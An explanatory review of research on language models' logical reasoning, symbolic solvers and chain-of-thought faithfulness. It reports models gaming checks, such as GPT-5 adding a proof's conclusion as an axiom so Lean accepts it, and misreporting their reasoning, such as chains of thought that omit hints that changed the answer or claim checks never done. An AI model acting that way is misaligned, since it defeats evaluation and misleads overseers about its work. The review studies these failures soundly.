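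Kim and colleagues tested whether models exploit this freedom. They use the term "formalization gaming" for errors that let a proof compile when a faithful formalization would not have, whether or not anything like intent is involved. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO, and ran each condition three times. In one setup, the model wrote the axioms, theorem and proof in a single pass. They also tried to provoke gaming by telling the model which answer to prove, trying both "true" and "false", and in some runs by hinting that a literal translation might not be enough.

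In the single-pass runs, between 87% and 99% of the outputs compiled, and the researchers found no systematic gaming. When the models could not prove the answer they had been given, they mostly reported failure. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked 124 wrong answers that had compiled proofs and classified the formalization as faithful in 95 of them. This is strange, because a valid proof from an accurate translation should give the right answer. Some of these cases must involve faulty or ambiguous problems, and the researchers found FOLIO problems whose premises contradicted each other. Other cases may be mistranslations that Claude missed.

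The results changed when the researchers split the work into two stages. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, then got them back with instructions to add a proof and change nothing else. GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that the researchers analysed further, the added axiom was the conclusion. Comparing the two versions of the code made these additions easy to catch. DeepSeek-R1 almost never altered the axioms in the second stage. Its errors were in the original translation, which had no earlier version to compare it with.

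One problem shows how poorly a score can reflect this difference. A premise states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule connecting a host city with the games held there. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. Lean accepted the resulting proof, but GPT-5 answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were already about the last Olympics, after noting in its trace that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Its proof compiled, and it gave the expected answer, "true". DeepSeek-R1 therefore gets the point for accuracy and GPT-5 does not, even though DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premise. Claude did not detect the mistranslation.

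So a high compilation rate is evidence that a model can write Lean, but only weak evidence that it translates problems correctly. Accuracy is better evidence, but a mistranslation can raise it too, as this problem shows.

### Testing whether a chain reflects the computation

Nobody can yet read a model's computation in enough detail to compare it with the written chain. Researchers instead look for behaviour that would be hard to explain if the chain were a true account. The two main methods date from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, and models then justified wrong answers without mentioning the bias. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, and *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that larger models tend to be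 less faithful by this test.

Results from edited chains are hard to interpret. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Paul and colleagues, in which models still gave the correct answer after the researchers masked parts of a chain or added errors. It concludes that the models had settled on their answers before writing the chains. But a model could also have noticed the edits and solved the problem again. If someone changes "Fay is second" to "Fay is third" in a chain for the slot puzzle, a competent reader will see that this breaks a clue and ignore the change. This explanation is more likely for easier problems.

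Planted hints avoid this difficulty. The researcher asks a question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer and the chain doesn't mention it, the chain has left out something that affected the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

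Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of visible answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the visible answer may just be a summary that leaves most things out.

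The exact percentages should be read with caution because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young classified the same 10,276 responses with three automatic methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The broader finding that reasoning models do better than others has more support. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often, across several types of cue.

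One study that Young reviews used 445 logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Helpful hints are the greater worry when measuring reasoning because they lead to a right answer with a plausible derivation, as with the answer key, and the evaluator sees no reason in the text to look further.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem without planting anything. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no, and collected ten responses to each question from 15 models. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 extra trials. When the places were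 swapped, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200. One of those incorrect responses gave the reason that places on different continents cannot be meaningfully compared this way.

Arcuschin and colleagues counted a question pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.5%, while DeepSeek-R1 was at 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 0.04% when it wrote a reasoning trace. Studies that plant hints report much worse figures, but the results are compatible because those studies count only responses that a hint had changed, whereas these percentages are shares of all the question pairs, most of which gave the models no trouble.

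For some of these pairs, rewording the question might have changed which facts the model recalled, and the chain could then be a true account of reasoning from different facts. To test this, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for pairs in which the model cited the same facts both times but argued differently. Across the models with enough pairs to analyse, these made up a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs. The researchers could also partly detect the lean towards yes or no inside the model before it began to write. Even so, they call their measure "behavioural", since it can show that a model's account is unfaithful but not that it is true.

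They also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard university mathematics competition. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a reasoning trace had to find every exponent for which an equation has whole-number solutions. It found that 1 works, tried a single example for 2, and then claimed that "careful examination" had ruled out everything from 2 upwards. The answer was right, but in a separate conversation the same model classified the step as invalid. This is plainly a failure of valid steps. It is also a failure of true account, mainly because of the claim about careful examination. If the model had written that it was guessing from one example, the step would still have been invalid, but the account would have been true.

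### Which sense matters for which purpose

Someone who only wants to trust an answer does not need a true account of how the model reached it. A valid proof from an accurate translation establishes its conclusion even if the model guessed the conclusion before finding the proof. A sound solver guarantees that the steps are valid, so checking should focus on the translation and, if a model writes up the result, the final wording.

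Auditing is more demanding. If the auditor wants to find which clue the system misread, a computed answer is very useful, because the error must be in the formalization that the solver ran. If the question is whether a hint or a prejudice influenced the model, the auditor needs a true account of that influence, which no solver can supply. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using chains of thought to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify good ones. A chain with no visible flaws may still have left out something that influenced the answer.

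Which sense of "faithful" matters for measuring the model depends on the score. For a pure pipeline, the relevant sense is accurate translation. In direct reasoning, a right answer can be evidence of the model's own reasoning even when the chain is not a true account of it, since the model may have done the work without writing it down. The evaluator still has to rule out hints, memorised solutions and lucky guesses. The chain must be a true account when the evaluator uses it to decide whether parsing, planning or execution went wrong. If the model reached its answer some other way, an error in the written arithmetic may have had nothing to do with the failure.

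## Using the language model itself as the symbolic solver

Several methods now have the model both formalize the problem and solve it. Ye and colleagues had used this simulated solver only as a control. Because no outside program does the search, the score should be better evidence of what the model can do. But these methods also add long prompts, second attempts or special training, any of which can raise the score, so it takes some work to find out what the score measures.

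### The four modules of SymbCoT

Xu and colleagues' method, Symbolic Chain-of-Thought (SymbCoT), uses the same model for four roles in turn, each with its own prompt and worked demonstrations. They tested it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In their running example, the question is whether a cartoon character called Ben is ugly or yellow.

The Translator receives the premises and the question in English and returns formulas. The premise that yellow cartoon characters are from the Simpsons becomes ∀x (Yellow(x) → Simpsons(x)), where ∀x means "for every x". The question becomes Yellow(ben) ∨ Ugly(ben), where ∨ means "or". The Planner receives both the English and the formulas and returns a list of steps, the first of which is to find the premises about Ben.

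The Solver receives the same paired text and the plan. It draws one inference at a time, names the logical rule behind each, and then gives an answer. The Verifier then receives everything so far. It compares each formula with its English sentence and checks each of the Solver's steps. If it finds a fault, it rewrites that part and may change the answer.

Every formula comes with its English sentence, so the Solver never has to rely on the formula. Xu and colleagues intended this because they think English captures information that is lost in symbols. But it makes the score harder to interpret. If the Translator reverses a clue, GPT-4 can still get the answer right by reading the English, so a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the formalization. Testing whether a model can solve a problem from its formalization alone would require hiding the English from the Solver, which Xu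 and colleagues didn't do in any of their experiments.

### What SymbCoT scored, and why

These are the percentages of questions answered correctly with GPT-4 in 2024. Questions in the LogicalDeduction test set require working out the order of three, five or seven objects.

| Test set | Questions | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | SymbCoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 500 | 98.79 | 83.20 | 99.60 |
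| ProofWriter | 600 | 68.11 | 79.66 | 82.50 |
| FOLIO | 204 | 70.58 | 78.92 | 83.33 |
| LogicalDeduction | 300 | 75.25 | 87.63 | 93.00 |
| AR-LSAT | 230 | 35.06 | 43.04 | 43.91 |

SymbCoT beat the Logic-LM pipeline on all five datasets, but some of these wins mean little. Its biggest lead was on PrOntoQA, where ordinary chain of thought had already reached 98.79 without any formulas. On AR-LSAT, the law-school puzzles, it led by only two questions, and in a separate chart Xu and colleagues give it only 41.30, which would put it behind Logic-LM. With GPT-3.5, however, SymbCoT lost to Logic-LM on FOLIO by 57.84 to 62.74 and led by less than a point on ProofWriter. Xu and colleagues also took the competing systems' scores from earlier papers, so differences in prompts may explain part of the gap.

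On FOLIO, Logic-LM had 95% precision (the share of its positive answers that were right) and 72% recall (the share of all positives it found), compared with 89% and 81% for SymbCoT. The language model in SymbCoT gave positive answers more often than Logic-LM's prover did, which raised recall by 9 points and lowered precision by 6.

To see which modules mattered, the researchers removed them in stages:

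| Test set | Answer only | Translator | Translator, Planner, Solver | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.40 | 98.60 | 99.00 | 99.60 |
| ProofWriter | 52.70 | 55.80 | 82.67 | 82.50 |
| FOLIO | 69.10 | 68.70 | 76.47 | 83.32 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.30 | 73.00 | 88.67 | 93.00 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.30 | 39.13 | 40.43 | 41.30 |

The Translator added 6.3 points on average, but most of that came from PrOntoQA. It added an average of about 2.6 points on the other four datasets. The Planner and Solver added 27 points on ProofWriter. Any written reasoning would have produced some of that gain, since chain of thought alone scored 15 points higher than answering directly.

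The experiments don't include a Planner, Solver and Verifier that work on the English text without formulas. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the symbols helped or whether GPT-4 does better whenever a prompt makes it plan, solve and check. More computation probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since taking a majority vote over several chains of thought raised the ProofWriter score only from 68.11 to 69.33 and lowered the FOLIO score from 70.58 to 68.14.

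So SymbCoT's score measures how GPT-4 performs with a particular set of prompts. Xu and colleagues accept that the method does not improve planning, which they say depends on the underlying model. Although they criticize external solvers, they propose adding one in an appendix, because exhaustive search is better at finding the right path. This fits the idea that a solver mainly contributes planning.

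### When the model checks its own work

The Solver's first step in the Ben example is "Yellow(ben) → Simpsons(ben)", which it labels modus ponens. Modus ponens derives B from "if A then B" and A. Nothing here establishes that Ben is yellow, so the rule doesn't apply. The step instead applies a statement about every x to Ben, which is universal instantiation. The inference is valid but mislabeled, and the second step repeats the mistake. The Verifier approved both steps and reported that they "correctly implement Modus Ponens".

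This mislabelling is harmless in itself, but the Solver names its rules so that its steps can be checked against them. A Verifier that made this comparison would have flagged the mismatch.

More serious cases appear in the appendix, which prints the prompts with a demonstration for each test set. In the ProofWriter demonstration, Anne is quiet, and the question is whether she is white. Under the rules, she is red because she is quiet, young because she is red, furry because she is young, and white because she is furry and quiet. The Solver gets as far as concluding that she is red but eventually answers "unknown", and the Verifier confirms this wrong answer.

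In the law-school demonstration, seven children share five lockers, and the question is which of five options must be true. The Solver concludes that option A "does not have to be true", then chooses A as the only option that must be. A happens to be correct. The Solver also rules out locker 3 for Nita because Fred has it, although the puzzle lets a boy and a girl share. The Verifier repeats this error and keeps the answer. By the researchers' own definition, this is a correct answer with unfaithful reasoning, which the Verifier was supposed to eliminate.

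If the model saw these demonstrations as printed, they taught it to approve bad reasoning. The Verifier's instructions also wrongly say to read "red, rough things are big" as meaning that red things are big and rough things are big. Anne's problem includes the rule "Young, green people are rough" and a green person, Erin, but nothing in it implies that she is young. The premises don't settle whether Erin is rough on the ordinary reading of the rule, but she is rough on the Verifier's reading. A Verifier that follows its instructions can therefore turn a correct translation into a wrong one.

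A little algebra shows how much the ablation can reveal about checking. Let a be the accuracy before the Verifier runs, b the share of right answers it spoils, and c the share of wrong answers it repairs. Then

accuracy afterwards = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c

On ProofWriter, the Verifier lowered accuracy by one question in 600. It may have changed almost no answers, or corrected about as many as it made wrong. On FOLIO, accuracy rose from 76.47% to 83.32%, so the Verifier must have corrected at least 29% of the wrong answers, even if it introduced no new errors. That is a real benefit, but a Verifier that is allowed to rewrite the solution gets a second attempt at the problem, which can succeed without finding what was wrong with the first.

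The printed examples show that the Verifier's approval doesn't guarantee a step is valid, but not how often it misses errors. The same model writes the steps and judges them, so a misunderstanding about lockers is likely to pass the check. A direct test would give the Verifier some steps with known errors and some valid ones, and count how many of each it approved. Xu and colleagues report no such test. The student judges' favourable verdict on FOLIO doesn't show how well the Verifier catches errors, since it could have removed flawed reasoning by solving the problem again instead.

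### LoGiPT: training on a solver's steps

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, changed the model instead of the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter models they worked with were poor at writing formalizations. Vicuna-13B's ran on only 17% of ProofWriter problems. The researchers therefore trained such models to write out the steps a solver would have taken, and called the result LoGiPT.

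The rule engine Pyke normally returns only an answer. Feng and colleagues modified its code so that it also printed each rule it applied, each name it substituted for a variable, and each new fact it derived. GPT-4 formalized the training problems, Pyke solved them, and the researchers discarded any that would not run. This left 41,433 examples from ProofWriter and 15,940 from PrOntoQA. (This would not remove mistranslations that ran, so some examples may show a correct solution to the wrong problem.)

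In each example, the model first receives the facts and rules without the question and derives everything that follows from them. One problem describes Dave as blue, furry and white. Furry people are quiet, so Dave is quiet. People who are blue and quiet are green, so he is green. Green, white people are nice, so he is nice. The training example treats the comma in this last rule as "and", unlike the SymbCoT Verifier. The model is then given the statement "Dave is not green", compares it with its list of facts and marks it false.

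This procedure requires almost no planning, because the model derives every possible fact rather than selecting the useful ones. LoGiPT's score is therefore mainly evidence about parsing and execution, even though the model works without tools at test time.

Before the training, the three models scored between 32.67% and 41.50% on ProofWriter with chain of thought. Afterwards they scored between 81.17% and 89.50%, ahead of Logic-LM with GPT-4. On PrOntoQA, the trained models scored about 96%, slightly below GPT-4 with chain of thought.

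But the test problems came from the same two datasets as the training problems, and further experiments suggest that the skill was fairly narrow. When Feng and colleagues rewrote the training steps in English, the best model fell from 89.50% to 52.33% on ProofWriter, and the other two fell to 66.33%. Training on both datasets together lowered PrOntoQA scores by 5 to 9 points. The researchers attributed this to wording, because PrOntoQA's rules mostly have the form "every A is B" while ProofWriter's are mostly "if someone is A, then they are B". These mean the same thing, so a general grasp of deduction should have carried over. LoGiPT's score is best read as a measure of how well a model has learned to imitate Pyke on familiar kinds of text.

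### Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought: a single prompt

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, used a prompt without special training or separate modules. The prompt numbers the problem's sentences as rules and demonstrates a notation for working through them. At each step, the model names a rule and the facts it is using, writes the new fact, and adds it to a running list called the knowledge base. It does not add facts already on the list, which helps it avoid loops. At the end, it writes a line that compares the question with the list and gives the answer.

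In Anne's problem, the list would begin with "Anne is quiet". The model would then add "Anne is red" from the rule about quiet Anne, "Anne is young" from the rule about red people, and so on until it reached "Anne is white". This only partly simulates a solver, because the model uses symbols to organise its reasoning but leaves the rules in English.

The table gives accuracy with ordinary chain of thought, then with the new prompt:

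| Model | ProofWriter | FOLIO | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.83 → 68.67 | 56.86 → 55.88 | 74.00 → 89.00 | 58.00 → 59.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.83 → 78.67 | 66.67 → 65.69 | 95.80 → 97.20 | 72.67 → 77.33 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.67 → 77.00 | 74.02 → 65.20 | 97.20 → 97.80 | 81.67 → 86.33 |
| GPT-4 | 67.41 → 77.09 | 67.65 → 74.51 | 91.00 → 100.00 | 73.33 → 86.33 |

The gains on ProofWriter are large, but how large a gain looks depends on the baseline. Qwen3-8B scored 60.00 on ProofWriter with no written reasoning, slightly better than with its chain-of-thought prompt. For GPT-4 on PrOntoQA, Nguyen and colleagues took a chain-of-thought score of 91.00 from an earlier paper, whereas Xu and colleagues listed 98.79. The new method beats the first score by 9 points and the second by about 1.

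All three open models did worse on FOLIO. Nguyen and colleagues explain that ordinary chain of thought brings in outside knowledge, such as the fact that the tennis player Djokovic is an athlete, while the new prompt keeps the model to the stated premises. If so, the lower scores may come from more disciplined reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also object that some frameworks use the model only for small steps and so never evaluate it on the whole problem. In their method the model chooses every step itself, in one continuous output, which is an advantage over having a program decide what the model does next. However, the demonstrations still supply an order of search, a way of keeping records and a final check. The same Qwen3-8B model scores 57.83 or 78.67 on ProofWriter depending on the prompt. The higher score is good evidence that it can carry out this procedure when shown how, and the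 lower score is good evidence that it doesn't reliably come up with an equally good one on its own.

### Solvers and proof checkers as teachers

Two methods from 2026 leave the solving to the model and use formal tools to train it. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models write the clues as formulas, alternate English explanations with formal steps, and then give an answer. The solver Z3 checked the steps during training, but the models worked alone at test time.

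A model can easily produce valid steps that make no progress toward the answer, so the researchers rewarded steps that were both valid and new. A step is new if it neither restates a clue nor follows from the earlier steps and the puzzle's basic rules. In the slot puzzle, "Fay is second" is new because no single clue gives it. "Eli is not second" then gets no reward, because two people can't share a slot. "Dana is first" is also new, because Fay's position alone leaves Dana two possible slots. Z3 checks both conditions against the model's own formulas, so the reward for valid steps does not depend on an accurate translation. The final answer has the largest weight in the reward, which somewhat encourages correct translation.

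The study separates the effects of the prompt, of training on answers and of feedback from Z3. On the ZebraLogic grid puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 24.00% before training. Asking it for formal steps lowered the score to 17.00%. Training that rewarded only correct, readable answers raised the score to 67.28%, and adding Z3's feedback raised it to 73.71%. So training on answers accounted for about 43 of the 50 points gained. Z3's feedback mattered more for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 38.57% without it and 54.00% with it.

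Some of the improvement may not have been in reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 6.95% on the law-school puzzles, where random guessing among the five options would get 20%, so it must often have failed to give a readable answer. One likely reason is that Ali and colleagues limited outputs to 8,192 tokens, which is tight for a model that writes long reasoning traces. Learning to finish within the limit would raise its score considerably without any improvement in deduction.

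Even an external check on every step can miss the reason an answer is wrong. When the fully trained 4B model got a grid puzzle wrong, 99% of its readable formal steps were still valid, so a checker of individual steps would have found few errors. The model had usually stopped too soon or started from a mistranslated clue. It wrote only about 9 steps on these puzzles, compared with 22 on the ones it solved.

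*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof checker Lean both in training and at test time. The model tries to prove the statement, tries to prove its negation, and argues that the premises settle neither, then chooses an answer. Lean checks the two proofs and returns any errors, and the model may revise a failed proof up to three times. If Lean accepts no proof, the model's choice stands. This replaces SymbCoT's self-approval with an independent check, but only for answers with an accepted proof.

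With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on six test sets rose from 80.70% to 96.53%. Supplying the problems in Lean's language raised accuracy to 90.00% before any training, which was more than half of the gain. Other AI tools had formalized the problems, and the researchers kept only those that passed Lean's checks. The 96.53% score therefore excludes most of the work of parsing the problems.

Chen and colleagues also included a control that most studies of this kind lack: they trained the model with random numbers as rewards. Rewards for correct, well-formatted answers raised accuracy from 90.00% to 92.70%, while random rewards raised it to 91.94%. The difference of 0.76 points could be chance on a test of 1,700 questions, so the 2.7-point gain cannot all be credited to learning from correct answers. More detailed rewards, which judged each line of argument separately, brought the model to 93.67%.

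## External and simulated solvers on the same fully specified problems

In SymbCoT, Xu and colleagues had the model solve its own formalizations. Cotnareanu and colleagues point out that SatLM had already included this option, that it proved "weaker than directly using an external solver" on fully specified problems, and that both groups worked on such problems. Yet SymbCoT with GPT-4 had outscored the Logic-LM pipeline on all five of its test sets. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments used different models and problems, and on one of SatLM's test sets the external solver had information that the model lacked.

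### SatLM's comparison

Ye and colleagues made the comparison with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. They tested it on 1,319 problems from GSM8K (which they call GSM), 1,042 CLUTRR stories about families, and GSM-Sys. GSM-Sys is a set of 547 GSM8K problems they chose because the human solutions seemed to use systems of equations.

In three of the conditions the model first wrote the constraints. Then either the solver Z3 solved them, or the model worked through them in text, or the model gave an answer immediately. Two other conditions had no constraints. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

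| Condition | GSM-Sys | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints, external solver | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |
| Constraints, simulated solver | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Constraints, immediate answer | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Chain of thought | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Immediate answer | 21.0 | 22.2 | 41.2 |

The external solver beat the simulated one by 14.9, 8.5 and 19.4 points. With this many problems, those differences are too large to attribute to chance, so Cotnareanu and colleagues report the result correctly.

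Writing constraints made little difference when the model answered immediately, except for a gain of 5.6 points on GSM-Sys. But the simulated solver, in which the model wrote constraints and then worked through the problem, beat ordinary chain of thought by about 8 points on GSM-Sys and CLUTRR. Ye and colleagues suggest that constraints are easier to write than a procedure because they stay closer to the wording of the problem. In support, they note that the model gave its constraints a higher probability than its Python-style programs on GSM-Sys and CLUTRR, and a lower one on GSM. This matches where the simulated solver gained most, though it compares constraints with programs rather than with chains of thought. The simulated solver gained only half a point on GSM, where problems often give the calculations in the order they need doing, which leaves less for constraints to improve.

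The simulated solver's prompt included the original question above the constraints, much as SymbCoT's Solver is given the English text alongside the formulas. The simulated solver's score therefore doesn't show how well the model could solve the problems from the constraints alone.

### What the external solver added

To find out why the simulated solver did worse, Ye and colleagues read 40 of its failures on problems the external solver got right. (Their percentages imply 40 for each test set.) They sorted the failures into planning errors and execution errors.

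| | GSM-Sys | GSM | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning errors | 72.5% | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Execution errors | 27.5% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

They conclude that most of the errors were planning errors. This is clearly true only of GSM-Sys. Across the three sets, 65 of the 120 cases were planning errors, a bare majority. With 40 cases each, the figures for GSM and CLUTRR are compatible with an even split.

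The planning category is also broad. One problem says that Peter, Paul and Jean are 100 years old in total, that Paul is 10 years older than John, and that Peter's age is the sum of Paul's and John's. If J is John's age, the total is (2J + 10) + (J + 10) + J, or 4J + 20. The model got 3J + 20, which made Peter 63.33 instead of 50. Ye and colleagues count this as a planning error, but it could equally be described as a slip in carrying out a sound plan. Some of the CLUTRR cases are more clear-cut. Asked how Ruth was related to Annie, the model went from Rosa to her daughter Lisa and back again, and concluded that "Rosa's mother is Rosa".

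Program-aided prompting is a useful cross-check because the model plans and an interpreter executes. It scored 72.8% on GSM, slightly more than the external solver, so reliable execution was all the model needed on these problems. On GSM-Sys it scored only 43.4%, 26 points below the external solver and lower even than the simulated one. On CLUTRR it scored 58.9%, about halfway between the two. These scores match the error analysis fairly well. An external solver takes over planning on every problem, but this makes much difference to the score only on some of them.

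### Were the problems fully specified?

GSM and GSM-Sys problems are mostly, but not strictly, fully specified. The problem about ages mentions Jean in one sentence and John in the others, so it has an answer only if they are the same person. The model wrote its constraints as if they were. A person would do the same, but the premise is not in the text.

CLUTRR is more of a problem for the reply. Ye and colleagues gave the external solver the kinship rules that the stories leave out, taking them from earlier papers. Their sample prompt for the simulated solver contains no such rules, so the model had to supply them itself. In one failure it reasoned that Helen's daughter is Joanne and Joanne's father is James, so James is Helen's son, when it should have concluded that he is her husband. Ye and colleagues classify such mistakes as execution errors, which made up 21 of the 40 CLUTRR failures.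 Those 21 failures therefore involved rules that were given to the external solver but not to the model.

The 19.4-point gap on CLUTRR therefore reflects two advantages, exact search and extra information. Including the rules in the model's prompt would have separated them. Cotnareanu and colleagues note that practitioners usually write the missing rules by hand and append them to each problem. By their own definition, CLUTRR was fully specified for the external solver but not for the simulated one.

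That leaves the two arithmetic sets, neither of which Xu and colleagues used when they tested SymbCoT on logic problems. Ye and colleagues ran the external solver on ProofWriter, where it scored 99.7% against 80.1% for chain of thought, and on the law-school puzzles, where it scored 35.0% against 23.5%, but they report no simulated-solver results for either. So the reply shows that an external solver can beat a simulated one, but not that Xu and colleagues' own comparison was wrong.

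### When a simulated solver can win

If a formalization is correct, a sound external solver that finishes always gives the right answer, so a simulated solver can at best match it. A simulated solver can do better only on problems where the formalization is wrong.

The earlier formula for a pipeline's score can be extended to cover this. As before, f is the chance of a correct formalization and g the chance that the pipeline gives the right answer despite a wrong one. Let s be the model's accuracy when it works through a correct formalization, and h its chance of a right answer despite a wrong one. Then

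external solver: f + (1 − f)g

simulated solver: fs + (1 − f)h

Subtracting one from the other shows that the simulated solver wins when

(1 − f)(h − g) > f(1 − s)

The left side is what the model gains by answering correctly despite bad formalizations, and the right side is what it loses by making errors on good ones. Suppose f = 0.8, g = 0.1 and h = 0.6, so the external solver scores 0.82. The simulated solver scores 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88 if s = 0.95, but only 0.64 + 0.12 = 0.76 if s = 0.8. The two score the same when s = 0.875.

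This threshold, above which a model gains from solving its own formulas, rises as its translation improves. With the same g and h, the simulated solver needs s above 0.5 when half the formalizations are correct, but above about 0.97 when 95% are.

A model can read past a missing bracket and make up for a fact missing from the formalization, as in the *Walden* example, so h is likely to be larger than g. If a pipeline falls back on chain of thought when its code will not run, g is higher and the simulated solver's advantage is smaller.

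A high h can also mean that the model is ignoring the formalization. Suppose it solves every problem from the English with accuracy d and only appears to use the formulas. Then s and h both equal d, and the "simulated solver" beats the pipeline whenever direct reasoning does. Something close to this may have happened on PrOntoQA. GPT-4's ordinary chain of thought had already beaten Logic-LM there by a wide margin, so SymbCoT could have beaten Logic-LM without any skill at working with formulas.

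Both papers can be right if s and h differed between their experiments. If we assume that wrong constraints never led to right answers, and that the model wrote equally good constraints in both conditions, SatLM's scores imply that s was about 0.79 on GSM-Sys, 0.88 on GSM and 0.72 on CLUTRR, so code-davinci-002 failed to solve many problems that it had translated correctly. GPT-4 was a stronger solver, and Xu and colleagues compared it with a pipeline whose formalizations often failed to run on the harder sets. It therefore had more failed problems to recover, and probably lost fewer of the problems that the pipeline solved. With the weaker GPT-3.5, SymbCoT scored below Logic-LM on FOLIO, as we would expect if s were lower. This explanation fits the scores, but neither group measured or reported s or h.

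### Predicting what Z3 will return

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Pretend Solvers?*, come closer to measuring a model's own reasoning by giving models code written for the Z3 solver and asking what the solver would return. On most of their problems, the possible answers were "sat", meaning that some values satisfy all the constraints, and "unsat", meaning that none do.

One of their experiments seems to favour simulation. With a weaker model than GPT-4, Logic-LM's code for PrOntoQA ran nearly every time, but the pipeline got only 61% of the answers right. A model that read both the generated code and the original English, and predicted the outcome itself, got 75.80%. So the pipeline's code was often wrong even though it ran, and simulation seems to have corrected many of the resulting errors.

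The other conditions in that experiment change the picture:

| Method on PrOntoQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| English only, immediate answer | 51.20% |
| English only, chain of thought | 72.00% |
| Chain of thought plus writing code | 76.80% |
| Logic-LM, external solver | 61.00% |
| Simulation from the code only | 50.20% |
| Simulation from the code and the English | 75.80% |

The questions are true-or-false, so 50.20% is about chance. When the model saw only the code, it scored nearly 11 points below the external solver. When it also saw the English, it scored 3.8 points above chain of thought without any code. Most of the simulated solver's success here must have come from reading the problem rather than executing the formalization. In the inequality, h was high because the English was available.

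Chen and colleagues also collected Z3 code with no corresponding English problem. Since the code itself is the problem, the model has nothing to translate, and accuracy directly measures s. They took 31 examples from a Z3 tutorial, 85 from the solver's own test files, and 102 from a 2023 solver competition, many of which came from industrial software. They tested ordinary chain of thought and a prompt of their own, which has the model look for values that satisfy the constraints, then look for a conflict among the constraints, and then choose the more convincing case.

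| Source of the code | Z3 | GPT-4 Turbo, chain of thought | GPT-4 Turbo, two-sided prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 100.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Test files | 98.8% | 81.2% | 83.5% |
| Competition | 97.1% | 52.0% | 58.8% |

The scores on the competition code are poor, given that each problem has only two possible answers. The chain-of-thought score is low partly because GPT-4 Turbo gave no definite answer on about a fifth of the problems, but it was right on only 66% of those it did answer. The tutorial and the test files are public, so training data may have helped with those.

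Some of the mistakes show a weak grasp of what a solver does. A model would find values that satisfied every constraint but still answer "unsat", apparently because other values also worked and it treated the problem as requiring a single solution. Or it would try one set of values that failed and conclude that no others could work. For instance, given x = 1 and x > y, it might try only y = 2 and answer "unsat", although y = 0 works.

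Z3 gave no wrong answers in these tests, but it scored below 100% because it sometimes returned "unknown". In a simple example from Chen and colleagues, Z3 cannot decide whether any x satisfies 2^x = 3, which a person can do with logarithms. Problems like this one violate the condition that the external solver finishes, so a simulated solver can do better even with a perfect formalization.

They also tested the claim that models tolerate syntax errors by introducing four kinds of error, such as unbalanced brackets and misspelled names, into ten programs each. Accuracy with chain of thought fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy with the two-sided prompt barely changed. Xu and colleagues were right that a model can continue past syntax errors that stop a solver, but whether it then answers correctly seems to depend a good deal on the prompt.

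### Varying the difficulty with 3-SAT

None of these test sets controls how much search a problem requires. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) controls this using 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three ways to satisfy it. The task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause is satisfied.

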